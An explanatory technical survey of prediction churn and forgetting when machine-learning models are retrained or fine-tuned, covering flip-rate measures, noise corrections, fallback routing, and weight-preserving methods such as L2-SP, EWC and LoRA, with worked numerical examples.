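Scientific training sets are often small, and a laboratory may retrain its model whenever new measurements arrive. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn in small neural networks that classify molecules and materials. For each of nine datasets, they trained ten networks, each on a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the training set but drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Two such samples share about 40% of the original examples.

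On average, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while churn ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%. On BACE, a dataset of potential drug molecules, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, but 16.1% of the predictions changed. A chemist who uses such a model to choose what to synthesise would get a noticeably different list after retraining.

Churn on BACE fell from 18.2% to 14.9% as the training set grew from 200 to 800 molecules, but was 16.1% with all 968. On the three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

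Prastalo and Jablonka then compared several ways to reduce churn. One averaged the predictions of an ensemble of five networks trained on the same sample from different initial weights. Others used a single network and averaged either its predictions while parts of it were randomly switched off, or its weights over the later part of training. None of these methods reduced churn consistently. They smooth out random variation in training, but each retrained model still depends heavily on its training sample.

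Bagging, which also averages several networks but trains each on its own bootstrap sample, worked much better. With five networks, it reduced churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without lowering accuracy, but it required five times the computation. The paper's own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different samples and penalises the KL divergence between their predictions in both directions. It reduced churn by a median of 65% compared with a single network and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. On three of the nine datasets, though, five-network bagging reduced churn more.

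These results come mostly from small networks trained from scratch, and bootstrap resampling changes the training data far more than most updates do. Twin-bootstrap also needed a much weaker penalty for a pretrained image model. The penalty strength chosen for the small networks lowered that model's accuracy by 26 points, while the weaker penalty preserved accuracy and still reduced churn. Prastalo and Jablonka also warn that a model's predictions can be stable but wrong.

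### New versions of language models

Language models add another source of churn. They often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may give different answers to the same question. To separate this noise from real change, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a question as changed only if its share of correct answers moved by more than the noise would explain.

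| Update | Change in accuracy | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Losses elsewhere offset most of the gains. Among the questions with a reliable change, Llama more often got worse on those in physics, and Qwen on those in law. A lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score might therefore have received worse answers to legal questions.

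Comparing the two Llama versions using one answer per question and no random sampling missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the apparent changes it found were not reliable. The evidence that Qwen got worse on some questions is weaker than the table suggests, because Cacioli found by shuffling the version labels that chance alone could produce as many worsened questions as he had observed. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the rates may differ in larger ones.

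### Fine-tuning the old model or retraining from scratch

Schumann and colleagues observed that fine-tuning from the old weights produced fewer new errors than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues measured its effect on churn by training one model on the original data and then fine-tuning it separately on each of the ten altered datasets. Disagreement fell by 28% to 36% on the four classification tasks, for example from 8.9% to 6.5% on the consumer complaints. Ensembles of five models reduced disagreement by 39% to 46%, but all five models have to run on every input.

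This comparison is indirect. Liu and colleagues measured how much the ten updated models, all trained from the same old model, disagreed with each other. They did not measure how much each one differed from the old model, which is the change a user would notice.

Krisiloff compared old and updated versions of a malware classifier at the security company FireEye. The old version was trained on files first seen between January and August 2017. He ran it on files from September and October, added the files it misclassified to the training data and produced two updated versions. He then tested them on files from November and December.

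| Model | Accuracy | Files newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 99.10% | – |
| Retrained from scratch | 99.33% | 246 (0.12%) |
| Trained further from the old model | 99.34% | 113 (0.05%) |

Further training more than halved the number of new mistakes, with no loss of accuracy. But this classifier was a collection of decision trees, and further training left the 1,000 old trees in place and added 100 new ones. Fine-tuning a neural network lacks this built-in protection because it can change any of the weights. Krisiloff also added a penalty against overfitting during the further training, which may have contributed to the result.

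*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) reports less encouraging results for neural networks. The old model was trained on 1,000 examples, and the new one on those plus 1,000 more. On 12 datasets of tabular records and measurements, starting from the old weights gave lower churn than starting from scratch on seven and higher churn on three. The comparison excludes the other two because starting from the old weights did not match the accuracy of training from scratch. It excludes nine of 12 image datasets for the same reason. On the remaining three, starting from the old weights gave lower but still substantial churn. On one set of photographs, churn was 48%, compared with 52% when starting from scratch.

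The loss of accuracy fits an earlier finding in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). An image classifier trained on half the data and then on all of it did worse on test images than one trained on all the data from the start, although both fitted the training data equally well. Starting from the old weights saves computation and often reduces churn, but the new model may be less accurate than one trained from scratch.

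All these comparisons kept the old data in the training set. Without that data, Pasupat and colleagues' parser forgot even when training started from the old weights, so churn in the old domains must have been at least as large as the drop in accuracy there.

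## Measuring forgetting and churn on the same examples

Developers can test a model on every task after every round of training, so a model that learns several tasks in a row has a whole grid of scores. Take an assistant that learns alarms, then music, then weather, with these invented accuracies:

| | Alarms | Music | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on alarms | 80% | – | – |
| After training on music | 85% | 90% | – |
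| After training on weather | 70% | 75% | 95% |

Write a(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and T for the number of tasks. The usual summary is the mean of the bottom row:

average accuracy = (1/T) Σ a(T, j), for j = 1 to T

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average accuracy as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. The first network forgot the old task, while the second never learned the new one.

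In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed a measure called backward transfer. It compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned that task:

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

Scores fell from 80% to 70% on alarms and from 90% to 75% on music, so backward transfer, the average change, is −12.5 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved scores on the earlier tasks.

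The forgetting measure, which Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from the best earlier score instead:

forgetting = 1/(T − 1) Σ [max a(i, j) − a(T, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1, with the maximum over all i < T

Accuracy on alarms once reached 85%, so both losses are 15 points and the measure is 15. This is larger than the 12.5 points above because training on music had improved accuracy on alarms, and training on weather then undid that gain too.

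After a single update, both measures reduce to the difference between two accuracy scores, with opposite signs. Neither shows which answers changed.

### Negative and positive flips

Suppose a developer runs the old and new models on the same 1,000 labelled requests.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
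| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, so backward transfer is +2 points and the forgetting measure is −2. Researchers often call losses (right to wrong) negative flips and wins (wrong to right) positive flips, so this update has 60 negative flips and 80 positive ones. If 30 of the 120 requests that were wrong both before and after the update also changed from one wrong answer to another, churn is (60 + 80 + 30)/1,000, or 17%.

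Some papers report the negative flip rate as a share of all examples, and others as a share of the examples the old model got right. Here, the 60 flips are 6% of all requests but 7.5% of the 800 that the old model got right. The gap between the two rates grows as the old model gets less accurate. If the old model gets 10% of questions right and the new model gets half of those wrong, the rate is 5% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

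In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The paper reports only negative flips, but the positive flips can be calculated from these and the change in accuracy. The flip rates below are shares of all problems.

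| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.2% | 39.7% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.6% | 78.0% | 2.5% | 13.0% |

On MATH, the new model failed on about a fifth of the problems that the old one had solved (9.1 out of 46.2). The model improved on GSM8K, but more answers changed between right and wrong there than on MATH (15.5% against 11.7%).

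Xu and colleagues argue that the fall on MATH comes from lost knowledge, citing a negative flip rate of 9.1% against a 6.5-point fall in accuracy. The negative flip rate can never be smaller than the fall in accuracy, so this comparison doesn't support their argument. Their example problem is more informative. The task is to find f(5), given that f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) and f(2) = 9. The old model identified f as an exponential function and answered 243. The new model skipped that step, treated f(4)/f(2) as f(3) instead of f(2), and answered 81. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning suppressed the model's use of its background knowledge, which is closer to the lost access described earlier than to erased facts.

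### When two generated answers count as different

For classifiers, churn is the share of examples whose labels differ between two models. Language models can express the same answer in different words, so comparing whole texts would put churn close to 100% for long answers. Researchers therefore usually extract the final answer and compare that. Sheng and Lu, for example, extracted the option letter for multiple-choice questions and the final number or expression for mathematics. They ran generated programs against tests, so two quite different programs that passed the same tests did not count as a flip.

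The extraction step can itself create flips. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that some models trained on code stopped answering with option letters. When the options were numbers, a model might give the number itself or put its answer inside a Python program. An automatic grader that looks for a letter would mark these answers wrong.

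The prompt matters for the same reason. Harmon and colleagues measured large losses when they tested code-trained models with a plain chat prompt, but much smaller losses when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format.

### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, a model can also pick the right option by chance and miss it the next time without having forgotten anything. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will produce negative flips on 25% of them, on average.

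Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either has the answer or picks uniformly among k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so a model with error rate e has lucky answers on e/(k − 1) of the questions. They estimate the flips due to chance as the old model's lucky share times the new model's error rate:

chance flips = e_old/(k − 1) × e_new

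If the 1,000 requests above were four-option questions, this would be 0.20/3 × 0.18, or 1.2%. Subtracting it reduces the negative flip rate from 6% to 4.8% of all questions. The correction for positive flips is the same size.

This probably subtracts too little, because questions that are hard for the old model tend to be hard for the new one as well. Under the same guessing assumption, the old model would be guessing on about 267 questions and the new one on 240. Suppose the new model has forgotten nothing, so the old model was also guessing on all 240 of those questions. A quarter of the old model's guesses on them will be right, and three quarters of the new model's guesses on those same questions will be wrong, which gives 45 negative flips, while the formula predicts 12. Real models don't guess uniformly, though, and a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option will flip less often,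 so accuracy scores alone can't determine the right correction.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of their results as shares of all questions, after the correction. They call the gains "backward transfer", although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure of that name subtracts losses from gains.

| Starting model | Further training | Lost | Gained |
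|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Large body of code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Small set of reasoning examples (LIMO) | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Large set of code reasoning (Nemotron) | 17.7% | 6.7% |

Llama's losses and gains almost cancel, so its average score shows little of the change. The changes also varied by subject. With instruction training, Qwen2.5 7B gained 19.0% and lost 4.2% on mathematics, but gained 5.2% and lost 16.5% on a small group of questions about sport and films. Some of the large loss in the last row comes from formatting, because that model is one of those whose answers were hidden in code.

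### Sampling noise

Harmon and colleagues also let the models choose tokens partly at random, so a question could flip between two runs of the same model. Cacioli addressed this noise with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. With p for the share of a model's ten answers to a question that are correct, the index is

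RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

S_diff is the standard error of the difference. To estimate it, Cacioli split each model's ten answers into two halves and measured how well the scores in one half matched those in the other. This gives a reliability r between 0 and 1. Each model's standard error is the spread of its scores across questions times √(1 − r), and S_diff is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

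For Llama 3 and 3.1, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff was 0.085 and the threshold was 1.96 × 0.085, or about 0.17. Since p changes in steps of 0.1, a difference of two correct answers in ten is enough to exceed the threshold.

That threshold is too low for questions of middling difficulty. If both models have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores on ten attempts will differ by two or more about half the time, so the index would often report a reliable change where there was none. The threshold is low because the method uses one error estimate for all questions, and the many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong make that estimate small. The binomial calculation suggests that the single threshold is not conservative for questions of middling difficulty, although Cacioli considers it conservative because separate thresholds for each level of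 difficulty flagged even more changes.

His percentages also depend on which questions are included. Qwen 3 did reliably worse than Qwen 2.5 on 12.7% of all 2,000 questions, but on 39.0% of the 652 left after he excluded those that both models always got right or always got wrong. The paper's figures for Llama are inconsistent. They imply 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another, so the share of the benchmark that changed could be 21% or 30%.

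Noise also biases any rate calculated only on questions the old model got right. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times out of ten, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Of the 454 that Llama 3 got right at most twice, Llama 3.1 did better on 163 and worse on none. Scores near the top have little room to rise, and some were high only by luck, so a second test tends to give a lower score even if the model hasn't changed. A negative flip rate calculated as a share of the old model's correct answers includes this effect, which can be estimated by running the old model twice and counting the flips between the two runs.

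Repeated sampling need not take much compute. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question give a reliability of 0.90 and recommends at least that many.

### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could predict which requests were likely to flip, they could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict flips in six updates of open language models. Five were between similar versions, with seven to nine billion parameters each. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger jump, which they treated separately.

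The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs). Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives negative flips as a share of the questions the old model got right.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
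| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons and fell by 0.6 points in the other, Llama on MMLU-Pro. The highest rate, for Mistral on MATH, comes from 248 flips among only 449 problems that the old model had solved. Those flips are about 5% of the benchmark's 5,000 problems. Lucky guesses account for much of the high rates on GPQA. Qwen 2.5 answered 147 of GPQA's 448 four-option questions correctly, and about two thirds of those correct answers would be lucky under the guessing assumption.

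Sheng and Lu tested whether various signals could rank the flips above the answers that stayed right. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, measured as the probability of its chosen option for multiple-choice questions and the average log-probability of the tokens for longer answers. They then added other signals one at a time to see whether the ranking improved on held-out data.

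Some of these signals came from one model, such as the gap between its two highest-scoring options or how widely its attention was spread over the question. Others compared the old and new models. Likelihood drift measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one, averaged over tokens. Token-level KL divergence compares the two models' full next-token probabilities at each step. Representation drift measures how far their internal states differ on the same text.

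On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely helped. The divergence between the two models' option probabilities scored almost 1. When the old answer is right, any change of answer is a negative flip, so the divergence mostly detects that the answer has changed rather than predicting that it will.

Confidence was usually enough on GSM8K as well, though it ranked flips less accurately there, with scores between 0.62 and 0.78. On MATH, adding likelihood drift and token-level divergence improved the ranking for three of the five updates. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3, adding divergence raised the score from 0.68 to about 0.77. These two signals helped most often on code, where a fluent program can have high probability and still fail a test. But the code results rest on few cases, with only 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval,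 and a signal that helped with one update could make the ranking worse with another.

The old model's confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but less well on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64). Combining several signals that compare the two models rarely did better than using the best one. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the old model's low confidence was actually associated with fewer flips on MMLU-Pro. These two models also tokenize text differently, so several of the signals could not be compared properly.

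### Sending risky requests back to the old model

All those scores depend on knowing which questions the old model got right, which nobody knows when the models are in use. When Sheng and Lu ranked all the questions instead, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, and returning those to the old model gains nothing. The scores for some comparisons between models fell less. On HumanEval, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5.

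They then simulated a fallback in which the old model handles the riskiest 10% of questions. For three combinations of update and benchmark, they compared confidence with a signal that uses both models. The last column shows how the two-model signal changed accuracy relative to using the new model for every question.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired, confidence | Flips repaired, two-model signal | Change in accuracy |
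|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Falling back to the old model repairs some flips but also discards the new model's improvements, so it may not improve accuracy. In the 1,000-request example, returning every request to the old model would repair 60 answers and break 80. A useful signal must identify requests where the old model is more likely to be right than the new one, which detecting change alone can't do.

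The only clear gain, for Gemma, is five programs repaired and two broken out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would have to choose and calibrate one on separate data. The developer would then have to keep the old model available and, for a two-model signal, run both models on every request.

### Forecasting forgetting from earlier fine-tuning

A team that often fine-tunes the same model can learn from its previous runs. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned a model separately on each of M new tasks and measured how much worse it then did on N examples from its earlier training data. Their table of results has one row per task and one column per example. Each entry is the rise in log perplexity, which is the average cross-entropy per token, or the drop in exact match.

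"Low-rank" means that a few patterns, mixed in different proportions, can approximately reproduce every row of such a table. Suppose one pattern is mostly damage to recipes and another is mostly damage to arithmetic. The team could fine-tune on a new task, test a small sample of old examples, estimate how strongly each pattern is present, and from that predict the damage to the other old examples. An earlier paper by Jin and Ren, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), also made predictions from associations between new and old examples.

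The perplexity version of the table records damage that a count of flips would miss, such as when a correct answer becomes less probable but is still the most probable. It can also record a rise in perplexity that no user would notice. Sheng and Lu note that both forecasting methods need statistics from repeated fine-tuning runs and a known list of tasks. A company that trains its own parser can collect these, but a customer who only receives a new version of a language model can't.

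## Keeping the new weights close to the old ones

A team that no longer has the old training data still has the old model's weights. If fine-tuning changes those weights only a little, the model's behaviour should not change much either. The simplest way to limit the change is to add a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

L_new(θ) + (α/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, called this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for the starting point of fine-tuning. They proposed it as a replacement for weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero. During fine-tuning, weight decay therefore pulls them away from the values the old model learned.

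They compared the two penalties on an image classifier that had learned to recognise either objects or scenes. After fine-tuning it on a smaller set of images, they put its old final layer back and tested it on the old task.

| New task | Old-task accuracy lost, weight decay | Old-task accuracy lost, L2-SP | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 24.1 points | 5.3 points | 79.6% | 84.2% |
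| Dog breeds | 14.1 points | 4.7 points | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 15.4 points | 4.2 points | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 16.9 points | 3.6 points | 85.3% | 86.4% |

L2-SP preserved most of the old accuracy and improved accuracy on the new tasks too. Weight decay may cause some of the forgetting by pulling the weights towards zero, so the table doesn't show how much L2-SP helps compared with no penalty. The gain on new tasks also depends on how similar they are to the old one. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found a similar gain on the set of objects, but L2-SP did worse than weight decay on image sets that differ more from the original training images.

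In the two-weight example, this penalty favours the wrong solution. The weights (2, 1) are the closest to the old weights (1, 0) among those that fit the new example, but they no longer fit the old one. Their squared distance from the old weights is 2, compared with 4 for (1, 2), which fit both examples. A stronger penalty only stops training partway between (1, 0) and (2, 1). With α = 2, the weights end at (1.5, 0.5), giving a prediction of 2 instead of 3 for the new example and 1.5 instead of 1 for the old one.

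### Elastic weight consolidation

In this example, the old prediction depends only on the first weight, so a better penalty would hold that weight in place and let the second one move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed such a penalty in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They named it elastic weight consolidation (EWC) because it acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that matter more to the old task.

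The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the old and new data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | old, new) = log p(new | θ) + log p(θ | old) + constant

The term log p(new | θ) is the new loss with its sign reversed. Everything the old data reveals about the weights is in p(θ | old), so a good approximation to that distribution could replace the data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights:

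−log p(θ | old) ≈ ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)² + constant

F_i is the precision for weight i, which is 1 divided by the variance. A high precision means a narrow curve, so the old data leaves little doubt about the weight's value.

The precisions come from the curvature of the old loss. Training ended near a minimum, where the slopes are close to zero, so a small change to one weight raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change. This matches the formula for the Gaussian, so the curvature can serve as the precision. Each pair of weights also has a curvature, which measures how a change in one alters the slope for the other. EWC leaves these out and uses only the diagonal of the full table of curvatures.

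EWC estimates the diagonal with a quantity called the Fisher information:

F_i = average over old inputs x of Σ p(y | x) (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

For each possible answer y, the formula squares the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weight and multiplies it by the probability the old model gives that answer, then sums the results. Near a minimum this approximates the curvature, but it needs only first derivatives and can't be negative. Sanders and Harang (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, tried using the second derivatives themselves in a malware detector, and about a third were negative. That version was unusable because a negative value makes the loss keep falling as a weight moves further from its old value.

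With λ for the importance of the old task, the complete loss is

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

A team has to calculate the F_i while it still has old data. After that, it needs to keep only the F_i and the old weights.

If the two-weight model's errors follow a Gaussian with a variance of 1, each F_i is the square of the corresponding old input, so the input (1, 0) gives F = (1, 0). The penalty therefore applies only to the first weight, and the weights (1, 2) make both the penalty and the new loss zero. Training with EWC fits the new example and keeps the old prediction.

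Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so the network had to learn to recognize the digits again. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty applied equally to every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task well. With EWC, it learned new tasks and retained the old ones.

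"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also tests EWC on a network that switches between ten Atari games during training. Each game counts for up to 1 point, which represents human-level play. Without EWC, the network's total score stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. The network also kept a few separate weights and a store of recent play for each game, so EWC was not the only means of preserving what it had learned.

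Other researchers have found a smaller advantage over the plain penalty. Li and colleagues added Fisher weighting to L2-SP, which reduced the loss of accuracy on the old task by only another 0.4 to 0.6 points. Sanders and Harang trained their malware detector on five months of files and then fine-tuned it on each of the next four months in turn, with about four million files a month. The plain penalty reduced both forgetting and learning, and at every strength the detector did worse than one retrained on all the data. EWC did somewhat better. Mixing old files into the new ones worked much better than either penalty, and adding EWC to the mixing brought the detector very close to full retraining.

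### Weights that matter together

The missing curvatures for pairs of weights may be one reason for these modest results. In the two-weight example, the old input was (1, 0), so only the first weight mattered. Suppose the old input is (2, 1) instead. The old weights (1, 0) then predict 2, which the developer wants to preserve. The new example is unchanged, and the new model must fit it exactly.

| Penalty | New weights | Prediction for the old input (should be 2) |
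|---|---|---|
| Plain squared distance | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | (1.4, 1.6) | 4.4 |
| Full Fisher information | (−1, 4) | 2 |

If the two weights change by d₁ and d₂, the diagonal penalty is proportional to 4d₁² + d₂². It penalizes a change to the first weight four times as heavily as an equal change to the second, but it penalizes every change. The old prediction changes by 2d₁ + d₂, which is zero if the first weight falls by 2 and the second rises by 4. The full penalty is proportional to (2d₁ + d₂)², so it is also zero for these changes. But the full table for n weights has n² entries, or about 49 billion billion for a model with seven billion weights.

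Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness when they added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one Atari game. Noise that mostly avoided weights with high Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher estimates of each weight's importance were useful. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to these estimates, did just as much damage as the noise that mostly avoided important weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

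### Frozen and shared networks

Freezing a weight is equivalent to putting an infinitely strong penalty on changing it. Li and colleagues found that freezing the early layers of their classifier considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay. But even with the best number of frozen layers, this classifier was less accurate on the new task than one fine-tuned with L2-SP and no frozen layers.

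Two papers freeze the old weights and add new ones, though researchers often cite them for constraining the distance between the old and new models. In *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2017) froze all the filters of an image classifier. A filter is a small block of weights that detects a pattern such as an edge. For a new task, each layer gets new filters that are weighted sums of its old ones. Training changes only the weights in these sums, the biases and a new set of final layers. A switch selects the original or the new filters, and selecting the original ones reproduces the old outputs exactly.

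This typically adds about 13% as many weights as the original network has, though the design used in the main comparison added roughly 21%. On eight sets of images, a single network with these additions averaged 86.5% accuracy, against 87.7% for eight separately fine-tuned networks. It needed 2.76 times as many weights as the original network, while the separate networks needed eight times as many. Choosing between two frozen networks, one trained on photographs and the other on sketches, raised the average to 87.8% but required 3.32 times as many weights as the original.

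The method requires each new filter to be a linear combination of the old ones, but doesn't penalise its distance from them. Suppose a layer has two old filters, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new filter could be (100, −50, 0), which is far from both, but could not be (1, 0, 0.01), which is very close to the first. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos point out that if every filter in the first layer ignored green and blue, no combination of them could detect those colours.

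Sarwar, Ankit and Roy (2017), in *Incremental Learning in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Partial Network Sharing*, froze the early layers of a classifier and shared them between tasks. For each new task, they copied the later layers and fine-tuned only the copy, with no penalty on how far its weights moved. The original layers stayed unchanged as a separate branch. Their network first learned 50 classes of small photographs, then groups of 20, 20 and 10 more. When they retrained only the last convolutional layer and the classifier, accuracy on the new classes was 8% to 12% lower than without sharing. When they shared only about 60% of the convolutional weights, accuracy was within about 1% of the result without sharing.

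Both methods preserve old answers fully only if each input's task is known. Sarwar and colleagues also tested a version that ran every branch and chose the most confident answer. If an old branch gave the correct class for a photograph a probability of 0.6 and a new branch gave a wrong class 0.7, the combined system would make a new mistake even though none of its old weights had changed. A voice assistant with a separate branch for each domain would have the same problem with a request that could belong to two domains.

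### Updating a semantic parser

Experiments on semantic parsers test distance penalties more directly on the kind of update a voice assistant needs. In *Update Frequently, Update Fast*, Lialin, Goel and colleagues (2020) wanted to save time by not retraining a parser from scratch, which could take weeks, every time developers added some examples. They assumed the old data was still available.

They removed most of the examples of one intent or slot from a training set, trained a parser on the rest, and then used the removed examples as the update. For instance, the old data had 15 requests that mentioned an event's organiser, and the update had 301. The table gives results for organisers and for weather requests, which came from another dataset. The class score combines precision and recall for the parts of the parse that involve the class, and a perfect score is 1.

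| Parser | Organiser: class score | Organiser: exact match, all requests | Weather: class score | Weather: exact match, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.35 | 81% | 0.93 | 92% |
| Fine-tuned on new data only | 0.23 | 78% | 0.59 | 67% |
| New data with EWC | 0.52 | 80% | 0.65 | 83% |
| Best method using old and new data | 0.74 | 82% | 0.97 | 94% |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.60 | 82% | 0.97 | 95% |

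Fine-tuning on the new data alone made the parser worse even at the class it was supposed to learn. EWC helped, but the parser needed old data to match full retraining. The best method trained on old and new examples together, gave the new ones extra weight, and sometimes added a distance penalty. Lialin and colleagues chose the best combination separately for each update, so a team that had to choose in advance might do slightly worse.

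The time saved varied a lot between updates. In the update for organisers, the parser matched full retraining after 3% of the training steps with EWC and after 6% to 10% without it. In another update, which added 1,500 examples of a navigation slot, the parser needed at least 29% of the steps to match full retraining without EWC, and the versions with EWC never matched it.

EWC was more useful for preventing losses that did not show in the overall score. Lialin and colleagues counted the classes whose scores fell by more than two standard deviations. In five of the six updates, combining EWC with sampling from the old data left the fewest such classes. For organisers, no class fell that far once the parser used at least 10% of the old data. They also tried freezing different parts of the parser, but this always did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

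A common shortcut for calculating the F_i replaces the formula above with the squared gradients of the loss on the old data. For a well-trained parser, the squared gradients are tiny because the loss is very flat near the end of training. In the two-weight example they are exactly zero, so the penalty would vanish. Lialin and colleagues avoided this by averaging the squared gradients over the whole of the original training.

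### Low-rank adapters

Developers of language models often limit the change in a different way, mainly to save memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Here, 16 is the rank of the update. Each unit of rank lets the layer adjust one combination of its outputs in response to one combination of its inputs. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

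LoRA limits the rank of the change to the weights but not its size. It would not help in the two-weight example because a single row of weights has rank at most 1, so even a rank-1 adapter could move it to (2, 1).

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. After LoRA training on programming questions and answers, the model solved 35.8% of a set of programming problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64, and 49.8% at rank 256, which was about the same as with full fine-tuning. On three tests of common sense and school science, used to measure forgetting, the model averaged 50.9% after LoRA training at rank 64 and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. The model forgot about as much when full fine-tuning was combined with weight decay or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

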